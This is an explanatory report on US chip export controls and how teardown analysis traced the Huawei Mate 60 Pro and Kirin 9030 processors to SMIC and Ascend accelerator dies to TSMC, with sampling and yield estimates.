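# Chinese chip breakthroughs and the question of export-control evasion: the Huawei Mate 60 Pro and the TSMC dies in Ascend accelerators

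## What do the US chip controls forbid, and what could explain a surprising Chinese chip?

On 29 August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei launched a smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor that US export controls had aimed to prevent. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chip, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) made it. SMIC is China's most advanced foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. It used a 7 nm-class process, a label that by convention names a manufacturing generation rather than the size of any feature on the chip. US rules had explicitly sought to keep Huawei and SMIC from making anything more advanced than 10 nm, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that the sanctions had failed.

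On 11 October 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It halted shipments to the customer and notified the US and Taiwanese authorities, according to an unnamed Taiwanese official in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). The chips went into Huawei's Ascend accelerators, processors for training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a teardown that found TSMC silicon in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. In a teardown, engineers take a product apart and image its chips.

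In both cases a sanctioned company had chips that the sanctions aimed to deny it. The phone processor was made in a Chinese factory, so it was evidence about what China can manufacture. The accelerator dies came from a Taiwanese factory and were instead evidence about how well a foundry knows its customers. Confusing the two cases would lead an observer to badly misjudge China's manufacturing capacity.

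### How firms make an advanced chip

An advanced chip passes through several companies, usually in several countries, and a government can try to block it at each of them.

Chip designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a circuit into a layout that a factory can print. CSIS found that only American companies have mature EDA software for 7 nm-class chips, and since 2020 US rules have stopped them from renewing Huawei's licences or sending it updates. But software is easy to copy, and industry officials told CSIS that Huawei most likely designed the Mate 60 Pro processor with a pirated version.

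The layout then goes to a foundry, which prints it on silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon that do the computing. A government can forbid the foundry from serving a named customer. This is hard to enforce because the foundry sees a design file and a purchase order, and a company in good standing can submit both on behalf of a barred company.

The foundry in turn depends on machines, chiefly from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. China has machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light but none of the newer ones that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, because only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines and the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China. The lack of EUV machines made processes beyond 7 nm much harder for China but did not rule out 7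 nm, which TSMC had brought to mass production by 2018 with DUV alone. The other machines, which deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, are hard to divide into permitted and forbidden ones. Industry sources told CSIS that 14 nm production and the more advanced generations after it sometimes share more than 90 per cent of their equipment. A factory can therefore buy a machine for a permitted process and later use it for a restricted one.

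An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor die to feed it data quickly. Packaging joins the two on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. A single processor die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, as Epoch AI explains, so designers put several in one package. The Ascend 910C joins two dies of the kind used in its predecessor, the 910B. Packaging can help a firm get round the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), because grouping several less advanced dies can recover some of the performance that the controls deny it. It also makes an accelerator's origin harder to trace, because the processor dies and the memory may come from different countries, with different dates and legal histories.

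### The controls from May 2019 to October 2023

Most of the controls are licence requirements, not outright bans. A seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and the rules state how officials will treat the application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse by default.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) first put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, the list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The listing took effect on 16 May 2019, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. Its grounds were an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran and obstructing the authorities. The listing did not stop American companies from selling Huawei the chips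 they made outside the United States. Nor did it stop HiSilicon from designing replacements for other American chips and hiring foreign foundries to make them, on production lines that relied heavily on American machines.

BIS tried to close that gap twice in 2020, both times through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The May amendment required a licence for chips made to Huawei's designs on certain US equipment anywhere in the world, if the maker knew they were going to Huawei, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Chips already in production on 15 May could ship for another 120 days. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will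 Cut Off Supply to Huawei In September* reports that TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and set 14 September as the last day for shipments.

On 17 August the Commerce Department (2020) extended the controls to chips made with US technology, whoever designed them, if a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said then, four years before TSMC's discovery, that Huawei had "worked through third parties" to get round the earlier rules.

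The controls came in stages, so Huawei had time to buy chips and built up roughly a two-year supply. The controls still hurt the company. Its revenue fell 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones, compared with 240 million in 2019.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, on much looser terms. Its rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and case-by-case review for everything else. Few machines are unique to advanced processes, so this wording blocked little besides EUV. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, that BIS granted to SMIC's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021. Industry sources told CSIS that refusals became the norm for SMIC's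 most advanced sites only after August 2021.

Until October 2022, the chip controls had mostly targeted named companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), published on 7 October, announced rules for China as a whole. They restricted sales of high-end AI chips, as well as equipment and help from US persons for Chinese factories that make processors at 16 or 14 nm and below or memory past certain thresholds. By July 2022 at the latest, SMIC was already selling 7 nm-class chips for cryptocurrency mining, made on its N+1 process. It had also been working since early 2020 on N+2, the process used for the Mate 60 Pro processor. Japan's equipment controls began only in July 2023, and the Dutch ones in September.

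Seven weeks after the phone's launch, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) tightened the countrywide rules. A new limit on performance density, roughly computing power per unit of die area, covered chips whose performance the US designer Nvidia had reduced to just under the old threshold. Licence requirements were extended to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS also gave foundries a set of red flags for recognising restricted designs ordered through an intermediary. TSMC's discovery of such an order came almost a year later.

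### Five explanations

When a Chinese product contains a chip that these rules should have prevented, the same five explanations recur. They differ in their standing under US law, in what they imply about China's factories and in the traces one would expect from the way each route works:

| Explanation | Breach of US law? | Implication for China's own capacity | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
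| Lawful domestic manufacture | No, but see below for Huawei | Real, and likely to grow | A Chinese foundry's die; ordinary purchase records for its machines |
| Domestic manufacture with unlawfully obtained tools or software | Yes | Real, but partly dependent on illicit supply | The same die; false end-use statements, rerouted shipments |
| Pre-ban stockpile | No | None | A foreign die or memory stack from before the cut-off; a supply that runs down |
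| Third-party diversion through a foundry customer | Yes | None in manufacture, some in design | A foreign foundry's die from after the cut-off; a customer with no clear use for it |
| Smuggled finished chips or memory | Yes | None | A foreign company's product from after the cut-off; resellers and odd shipping routes |

Lawful domestic manufacture was a serious possibility for the phone's chip because SMIC could buy so much of its equipment openly. Chinese imports of chipmaking machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. But it is disputed whether manufacture for Huawei can be called lawful. The 2020 rule covers transfers inside a country, so SMIC needs a US licence to deliver a Huawei-designed die made on the relevant US machines, even to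 another Chinese company. CSIS found that no 7 nm factory anywhere operates without controlled US technology, though in 2023 it still regarded the legal question as open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's firmer *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) described certain Chinese AI chips, including Ascend models, as "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls". On that reading, SMIC could own every machine lawfully and still break US law by delivering to Huawei. Lawful domestic manufacture is still a useful category, because an estimate of future output depends on how SMIC gets its machines and spare parts, and hardly at all on whether its deliveries are legal.

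A die made on an unlawfully obtained machine looks the same as one made on a lawful machine, so a teardown can't tell them apart. The evidence has to come from sellers' files, customs data or informants, and in 2023 it was thin and contradictory. The consultancy SemiAnalysis argued that SMIC was buying tools supposedly for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. Some industry sources told CSIS that SMIC bought US equipment through shell companies; others said the rumours about whole machines were entirely false and that only parts were being diverted. A documented case came in February 2026, when the US toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The case covered 56 unlawful re-exports to SMIC worth about $126 million,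 according to *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fenwick. US prosecutors had been looking into such sales since 2022. The case does not establish whether any of those machines made phone processors.

Whether a pre-ban stockpile could explain a chip depends mainly on when its parts were made, but the controls took effect on different dates for different buyers. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came under countrywide control only in December 2024, so a Chinese company off the Entity List could buy it lawfully until then. Huawei had been under the wider rule since August 2020, and a purchase on its behalf would probably have needed a licence. Korean memory from 2023 inside a Huawei accelerator is therefore suspect even though it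 predates the countrywide ban. The Mate 60 Pro raised the same question because it contained memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix, which said that it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating.

Third-party diversion requires a foundry that does not know, or does not ask, who the real customer is. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei used design firms as intermediaries to have Ascend dies made at TSMC, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites a reported total of 2 million dies. The foundry's liability depends on what it knew. It also has the best evidence, because it holds the layout, the order book and the wafer count.

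Chips are easier to smuggle than chipmaking machines, as CSIS points out. Factories make chips by the million, and they can be hidden inside other equipment, whereas the machines are heavy, are made in small numbers and need expert installation and maintenance. Singapore charged three men with using false pretences to obtain $390 million worth of servers containing Nvidia processors, which then went to Malaysia. Such goods carry the maker's own markings, so there is seldom doubt about who made them, and the question is usually how they travelled.

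Different parts of the same product can have different explanations, so a single label such as "domestic" or "evasion" does not fit the whole product. The Mate 60 Pro contained a die that SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made on machines it had largely bought within the rules. The die was probably designed with pirated software, and the phone also contained Korean memory of unexplained origin. The Ascend 910C combined diverted TSMC dies with Samsung or SK Hynix memory that may have been stockpiled, smuggled or both.

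The chip controls are US regulations, which reach foreign companies through their dependence on US technology. China never agreed to them and has answered with export controls and antitrust cases of its own. A Chinese firm that misleads an American seller therefore breaks US law but no promise made by its government. The five explanations would also have to be judged differently under a compute cap, meaning an agreed limit on AI computing power or on the amount that may go unmonitored. Lawfully stockpiled chips would add as much to China's total as smuggled ones, and a domestically made accelerator would be allowed if China declared it and stayed under the limit.

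## How does a teardown show who made a chip, and when?

To choose between the five explanations, analysts first try to determine which foundry made the die and roughly when. They can learn much of this from the chip itself.

Teardown techniques are older than the export controls. Chip companies have long paid specialists to take rivals' products apart, to prove patent infringement or learn how a competitor solved a problem. Torrance and James, who worked at one such firm, Chipworks of Ottawa, described the methods in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*. They noted that shrinking circuits had made simple teardowns obsolete and forced analysts to use more sophisticated equipment.

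### From the shop to the microscope

A teardown starts with buying the device. TechInsights, the best-known teardown firm, based in Ottawa, had a Mate 60 Pro in its offices less than a week after the phone went on sale in China, according to its vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, in *Huawei Strikes Back*. Accelerators are harder to find because they go to data centres, not shops, but heise online's *Surprise* reports that TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei card for AI servers.

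Analysts read the marks on the package before opening it. The Mate 60 Pro's processor is marked Hi36A0 GFCV120, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*. Wccftech reports that the Kirin 9020, from Huawei's next generation of phones, is marked Hi36C0 GFCV110. Part numbers like these point to the designer, HiSilicon, but not to the foundry.

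Many packages also have a date code, usually the year and week in which a factory sealed the die inside. One such date helped to settle who made the Kirin 9006C, a 5 nm processor in a Huawei laptop. TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made it, though some observers had suspected an advance by SMIC. The chip closely resembled a Kirin 9000 with a package date in week 35 of 2020, according to TechHQ's *A teardown of the latest laptop shows a chip made in Taiwan*. Week 35 was in late August, about three weeks before TSMC's last day for shipments to Huawei, so old stock is enough to explain the chip.

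A date code gives the latest date the die could have been made, because packaging comes after the wafer. A genuine code from before the cut-off therefore proves that the die was made before it too, but a die with a later code could be recent or could come from a wafer stored for years. The manufacturing process gives the earliest possible date, because no die can be older than the process that made it. Samsung made the memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro, a Huawei phone processor from late 2025, with a process it has run in volume only since 2022, so Huawei can't have stockpiled that memory before the 2020 rules.

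The next step destroys the sample. Hutcheson's colleagues stripped away the epoxy around the phone processor and sanded down the chip from the Atlas card. They then photographed each bare die, looking for lettering and for structures they knew from other chips. Such features on the Mate 60 Pro die pointed to SMIC before the detailed measurements were complete, according to TechInsights.

Die size is a weaker clue. TechInsights put the new die at 107 square millimetres, 2 per cent larger than its TSMC-made predecessor at 105. But measuring the same die to a different edge can change its area by more than that. The new die is 10.50 by 10.23 mm between the protective seals near its edges, while the full piece of silicon is 10.66 by 10.39 mm, about 3 per cent larger in area.

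The floorplan (the arrangement of processor cores, memory and other blocks) is more useful. It mainly identifies the design, but it can also show a change of process. If a block has the same internal structure as in an earlier chip but takes up less area, the foundry has probably moved to a denser process.

To identify the process itself, analysts cut thin slices through the die and image them with a transmission electron microscope, which passes a beam of electrons through each slice. They cut in two perpendicular directions because each cut shows only some of the structures. Many of the images SemiAnalysis took of the Kirin 9030 are about 560 nanometres wide, on a die of roughly 140 square millimetres, so analysts must know exactly where a cut has landed. SemiAnalysis's engineers initially mistook one image for an unusual logic circuit with three fins of one type and five of another in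 each row. X-ray chemical analysis showed that they had cut into a block of memory beside the graphics processor.

### The measurements that identify a process

In transistors of this generation, current flows through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins, and a gate lying across the fins switches it on and off. Fin pitch is the distance from one fin to the next, and gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. Metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in a given wiring layer. These layers sit above the transistors and are numbered M0, M1, M2 and so on from the bottom. Designers assemble circuits from standard cells, small blocks of transistors that sit in rows of equal height, called the cell height. Cell height multiplied by gate pitch largely determines how many transistors fit on a square millimetre.

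These dimensions identify a process because the foundry fixes them and its customers must design around them. Changing one means redeveloping the steps that produce it. This holds for the fins, gates and lowest wiring layers. The upper layers depend much more on the individual design, so two phone processors made with the same process can look very different there.

A single dimension is not enough to determine a chip's process generation. When SMIC's 7 nm-class process first came to light, some observers argued that it was a relaxed 10 nm process. According to SemiWiki, an industry site, its gate pitch and M2 pitch were the same as on TSMC's 10 nm process, and its fin pitch was larger. But its cells were only 6 wiring tracks high, compared with 8.25 at TSMC and 8.75 at Samsung for 10 nm, so many more of them fitted into the same space. TechInsights put SMIC's N+1 in the 7 nm group because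 of its cell height, according to Clarke in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. The generation label is a judgement, and people can dispute it even when they agree on every measurement and on who made the chip.

### A worked example: the Kirin 9030

Huawei's Mate 80 phones, released in late 2025, contained a new processor, the Kirin 9030. Outsiders' guesses about how it was made included a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process and an improved N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap that could settle the question. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3, a version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology with smaller features that was still well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

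Six months later SemiAnalysis published dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared the Kirin 9030 with the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor from TSMC's N6. That process is a later member of TSMC's 7 nm family and uses some EUV. The comparison, in nanometres, looks like this:

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
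| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Gate pitch | about 63 | 57 | 57 |
| M0 pitch | about 40 | 32.5 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch | about 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | about 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | about 40 |

The approximate N+2 values follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give. For example, the gate pitch shrank by 9.5 per cent to 57 nm, so it was about 57 / 0.905 = 63 nm in N+2.

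When N+2 was SMIC's best process, gate pitch alone could distinguish it from TSMC's N6, because N+2 has a gate pitch of 63 nm and N6 has one of 57 nm. Gate pitch cannot distinguish N+3 from N6, because both are at 57 nm. M2 does not distinguish them either, so an analyst has to compare cell height, which is 5 per cent smaller on N+3, as well as M0 and M1.

The processes differ most in M1, one of the chip's metal wiring layers. TSMC's N6 has one M1 wire per gate, while SMIC's N+2 and N+3 have three for every two gates. The position of the gate's electrical contact also differs: it sits directly above the working part of the transistor on N+3, which saves height, but off to the side on N6.

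The analyst needs the whole set of dimensions because foundries borrow one another's solutions. TSMC used the three-to-two ratio on N7+, a process whose only customer was Huawei, so the ratio rules out N6 but not old TSMC stock. A new process also has no reference specimen, so the analyst looks for features it shares with the foundry's earlier processes. N+3, for example, has the same M1 ratio, M3 pitch and top two wiring layer dimensions as N+2.

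Ahmad and Wagner took the measurements in the table from a handful of cuts, and they advise treating the absolute sizes of the smallest features as approximate. On N6, they measured M2 at about 43 nm where they expected 40, probably because the wires were sparse at that spot, and fin pitch at 34 nm where the usual figure for the 7 nm family is 33. Errors of that size are too small to explain the 19 nm difference in M1 or the 7.5 nm difference in M0. But they make the 4 nm difference in M3 doubtful as evidence, along with the difference in fin pitch, which is 30 to 32 nm on N+3.

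The die photographs provide a rough check on the N+3 figures. Cell height and gate pitch each fell by about 9.5 per cent from N+2, so a standard cell should be about 18 per cent smaller in area (0.905 × 0.905 = 0.82). In the photographs, a 128-kilobyte block of cache memory shrank from 0.0477 to 0.0392 square millimetres, also 18 per cent. A processor core with almost the same architecture shrank by about 22 per cent, and a tighter layout probably accounts for the extra reduction.

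The same images contain indirect evidence of how SMIC printed the chip. DUV light can't directly print lines 32.5 nm apart. Instead, a factory can print coarser lines, coat their sides and keep the coatings as a pattern with half the spacing, then repeat the process to halve it again. This leaves small, regular differences between neighbouring lines. Ahmad and Wagner found M0 wires alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which they treat as consistent with two rounds of halving. The cross-sections can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but not the wavelength of the light, and Ahmad and Wagner don't use them to attribute any layer to EUV or to rule it out. The conclusion that SMIC made the chip without EUV therefore also depends on the belief that China has no EUV machines.

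By Ahmad and Wagner's calculation, SMIC's N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. But the chip performs like Android flagships from three years earlier, and its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work on one watt. The comparison in their title is also easy to misread. SMIC's narrowest metal pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's current laptop chips, but N+3 has 38 per cent fewer transistors per unit of area than the densest version of Intel's process. Ahmad and Wagner call the headline figure cherry-picked.

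### What the silicon cannot show

A die contains no record of who ordered it. After TechInsights traced the processor on the Atlas card to TSMC, heise online still listed three possibilities: stock from before September 2020, continued production by TSMC directly or through a third party, and an unexpectedly exact copy by SMIC. Determining which was correct required documents and order books.

A teardown also cannot show whether a transaction was legal. The Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro, for example, may have come through a distributor, a reseller or some other route, and its age does not show who along the way knew it was going to Huawei.

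Even the foundry's identity may become harder to establish. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If several companies run the same process, a chip's dimensions will still identify the process but not the company that made it. This matters a great deal for sanctions against a named firm, but little for a count of China's total output.

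Teardowns also give no production figures. Analysts see only chips that worked well enough to sell, so they can't count the failures to calculate the yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 will have low yields on AI processors, because the process is new, depends on DUV and would have to produce much larger dies than a phone needs. This is plausible, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect, but a forecast deserves less confidence than the same firm's measurements of a chip it has examined.

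### How many samples would be enough?

Finding one foreign die in a teardown proves only that Huawei obtained at least one. Analysts need multiple samples to estimate the share of foreign dies in its output, and the number required rises quickly as the share falls.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all accelerators contain foreign dies and that analysts pick *n* accelerators at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of being domestic, so the probability that every one is domestic is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one foreign die, that probability must be no higher than 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

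n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to the next whole number. If half of the accelerators contain foreign dies, 5 samples are enough. If a tenth do, it takes 29, and if a hundredth do, 299.

By the same formula, five domestic dies out of five would rule out only a foreign share above about 45 per cent, at the same level of confidence. One foreign die out of five would be compatible with any foreign share from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. Analysts would need about 385 samples to estimate a share near one half to within five percentage points.

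Once analysts have measured one die from each foundry, a photograph could be enough to sort the rest by foundry, because a design has to be laid out differently for each process, but each test would still destroy a working accelerator.

All of this assumes random samples, but purchases are not random. Phones from one shop in one week probably share production batches, so five of them may provide little more information than one. Launch stock may differ from what the factory ships a year later, and the foreign share changes as a stockpile runs down. In the Kirin 9030 teardown, for example, some of the Pro Max phones that SemiAnalysis obtained had memory from Samsung, and others had memory from the Chinese maker CXMT. A laboratory that bought only one Pro Max could have reported either company as the supplier.

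Accelerators are harder to sample representatively. Huawei had reportedly been selling systems with the 910B to large Chinese cloud companies since 2022, without official documentation, and it denied launching the chip. A foreign laboratory gets whatever someone is willing to resell, and those units may come from one customer or one early batch. A company that expected teardowns could also reserve its domestic dies for the products most likely to reach a foreign laboratory, and the formula does not account for such deliberate selection.

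### The firms that do the work

TechInsights, a commercial firm, did most of the public teardown work on these chips. The private equity firm Oakley Capital bought a majority stake in 2017, and CVC (2021) announced a deal that made a newer Oakley fund and CVC's growth fund its owners. Under this ownership TechInsights moved from one-off projects to subscriptions, and 65 per cent of its revenue became recurring, according to Oakley Capital. Private Equity Wire reported at the time of the 2017 purchase that the firm's customers included the top ten semiconductor companies. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process*.

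SemiAnalysis publicly entered the field in June 2026 with a teardown of the Kirin 9030, after spending 18 months building a laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon. In the article presenting its findings, it also invites readers to commission teardowns and says that TechInsights is up for sale and has neglected to invest in equipment. SemiAnalysis has an obvious interest in the comparison, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* points out that nobody had officially confirmed a sale.

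Both firms profit from being early and from surprising results, which is a reason to be careful with their headlines and forecasts. They have much less incentive to misreport a pitch or name the wrong foundry, because others can check. Customers rely on such work in patent disputes, where the other side can cut open a chip of its own, and anyone can buy a phone and do the same. A third firm's report, Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, counts the same 13 metal layers in the phone's processor as TechInsights and also attributes the chip to N+2, though it describes that attribution as an assumption.

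Hobbyists and smaller outfits add checks of varying strength. SemiAnalysis used a die photograph by one of them, Kurnal, for the Kirin 9020, which it had not taken apart. In September 2026 Kurnal published photographs of the next processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two dies of about 121 square millimetres each. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an online commentator used these pictures to assign the logic die to N+3 and the memory die to N+2. That may well be right, but without published cross-sections it is weaker evidence than the work on the Kirin 9030.

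A finding is harder for outsiders to check when they can't see the numbers behind it. TechInsights offered its Mate 60 Pro briefing free to anyone who registered, but it sells most of its detailed results. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* lists the dimensions TechInsights measured, but their values are available only on the firm's platform. SemiWiki's author knew the main pitches of SMIC's earlier process but didn't publish them because TechInsights sells them. SemiAnalysis published its pitch figures openly but reserved its analysis of materials and process steps for subscribers.

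The secrecy has already led to at least one misreading. TechInsights publicly described N+3 as a "scaled extension" of N+2. Tom's Hardware inferred from that wording that the gate pitch and the basic shape of the transistors had barely changed, but SemiAnalysis later measured a gate pitch 9.5 per cent smaller.

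## Was the Mate 60 Pro processor domestic progress, evasion or both?

The processor was probably both domestic progress and evasion. SMIC made the chip, the Kirin 9000s, in China, and could have done so entirely with machines it had bought lawfully. But Huawei probably designed it with unlicensed American software, and SMIC appears to have broken the 2020 rule on supplying Huawei when it delivered the finished chips.

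### The launch and the competing guesses

Huawei released the phone with little publicity during US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's four-day visit to China. Jordan Schneider argued in ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) that Beijing must have approved the timing. In CSIS's *China’s Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, Paul Triolo cited unnamed sources who said that Huawei had objected to the launch date but was pressured into it from the highest levels. If they are right, the date is poor evidence that SMIC was ready for volume production.

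Outsiders disagreed about where the processor came from, and one guess was SMIC. According to CSIS's Gregory Allen, by July 2023 Chinese industry executives were commenting publicly on reports that Huawei would return to 5G phones with a 7 nm-class SMIC chip.

The other guess was that the processor came from a stockpile of chips TSMC had made before the ban. Its name made this plausible, because TSMC had made the similarly named Kirin 9000 for Huawei in 2020 on its 5 nm process. But Huawei had reportedly used up its stock of 7 nm chips by the third quarter of 2022, as Matthew Schleich and William Reinsch pointed out in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*.

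Within days, TechInsights identified the chip's process as SMIC's N+2. Features on the die had pointed to SMIC, and the first laboratory results then showed a process finer than SMIC's 14 nm but coarser than 5 nm, which ruled out a relabelled Kirin 9000. Measurements of the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the lowest wiring layers placed the process in the 7 nm class.

Huawei's new flagship processor was a manufacturing generation behind the one it replaced. The two dies were about the same size, but the new one's coarser process fit fewer transistors into that area.

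According to Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress*, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies held a weaker version of the stockpile theory. They believed that SMIC could make only a very small volume of chips and that Huawei might be using old TSMC chips in some of the phones. A handful of teardowns can't rule this out, but a processor from 2020 would have had a different design. Hogan reports that Huawei had designed or adapted four of the new chip's eight processor cores and its graphics processor, whereas the earlier chips relied on designs from the British company Arm. Ordinary testing software would probably have revealed the difference to owners.

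Hogan's supporting evidence was the SK Hynix memory that early users found in the phone. This is weak because Huawei bought memory and processors from different suppliers, under rules that changed at different times, so a stock of Korean memory would not imply a stock of Taiwanese processors.

The origin of the memory remained unclear. ChinaTalk called it the one glaring exception among mostly Chinese components and hoped that Huawei had merely stockpiled it before the sanctions. Huawei may have used foreign memory because YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, had been under a near-total US export ban since December 2022. The phone as a whole was much less domestic than its processor. According to Hogan, TechInsights estimated that Chinese factories had made between half and two thirds of the silicon in Huawei's new phones, up from a third before.

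### The earlier signs

SMIC's 7 nm-class production was public knowledge more than a year before the phone went on sale. In July 2022, TechInsights reported on SMIC's N+1 mining chip and concluded that SMIC had been able to make such chips since 2021 and had moved from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung. It also found many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm process. Hogan thinks the speed is plausible partly because SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had been a TSMC executive.

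A mining chip is easier to make than a phone processor because it lacks the dense blocks of static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the die, that a phone processor needs. TechInsights reported in *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* that the Kirin 9000s was the first commercial chip it had found from a Chinese foundry that combined such a process with all the functions of a full system-on-chip, including SRAM. Allen argues that SMIC mainly needed more skill with the equipment it already had, not necessarily more equipment.

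SMIC's plans were also visible by June 2020, when Guolian Securities, a Chinese investment adviser, reported that SMIC intended to process 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in SN2, its most advanced factory in Shanghai. SMIC was already working on N+2 by then, so most of the development probably came before the October 2022 controls. In August 2023 the Mate 60 Pro provided the first proof that SMIC could make a complex consumer chip in commercial quantities.

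### Printing fine lines with coarse light

The chip was also surprising because SMIC had no EUV machines. But TSMC had reached 7 nm without them by using multi-patterning, which builds up one fine pattern from several coarser ones.

The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The smallest spacing they can print in one exposure is, in theory, the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. With an aperture of 1.35 this gives

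193 / (2 × 1.35) ≈ 71 nm,

and in practice the limit is nearer 80 nm. The wires in N+2's M1 layer are only about 42 nm apart.

To make them, a factory can first print every second wire at a spacing of 84 nm, which is easier to print, and etch that pattern into the wafer. It then prints the remaining wires in the gaps. The two patterns must line up almost perfectly. If the second lands 3 nm to one side, every wire is 3 nm too close to one neighbour and 3 nm too far from the other, and a larger error can cause a short circuit. Finer patterns need more rounds of printing and etching, or a method that coats the sides of printed lines, which Ahmad and Wagner inferred was used for N+3.

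Schleich and Reinsch put the number of passes at three or four for a 7 nm-class chip. A layer that needs four passes occupies a lithography machine about four times as long as a layer that needs one, so the same machines produce fewer wafers. Each pass can also introduce defects. For example, if every extra pass spoiled 1 per cent of the dies, 30 extra passes would leave 74 per cent working (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

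Estimates of SMIC's yield in 2023 varied widely, and none came from the company's production records. Schleich and Reinsch wrote that it could be as low as 15 per cent, industry sources told Allen that it was roughly 50 per cent, and TechInsights expected more than 50 per cent because the chips it had examined were in good condition. TSMC had reached 76 per cent on its 7 nm process in 2017, before it introduced EUV, so using DUV did not make a low yield inevitable.

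Yield was central to the argument over whether SMIC could make the chip "at scale". One industry source told Allen that SMIC could process 35,000 advanced wafers a month and used about a third of that capacity for 7 nm. Allen assumed 550 Huawei chips per wafer. At that rate, SMIC could make about 77 million chips a year if every chip worked, 38 million at a yield of 50 per cent and 12 million at 15 per cent. Huawei reportedly expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chip in 2023 and up to 60 million in 2024. The existing lines could therefore have supplied enough chips for 2023 at a yield of 50 per cent, but not at 15 per cent. Supplying 60 million in 2024 would have required more capacity or a higher yield.

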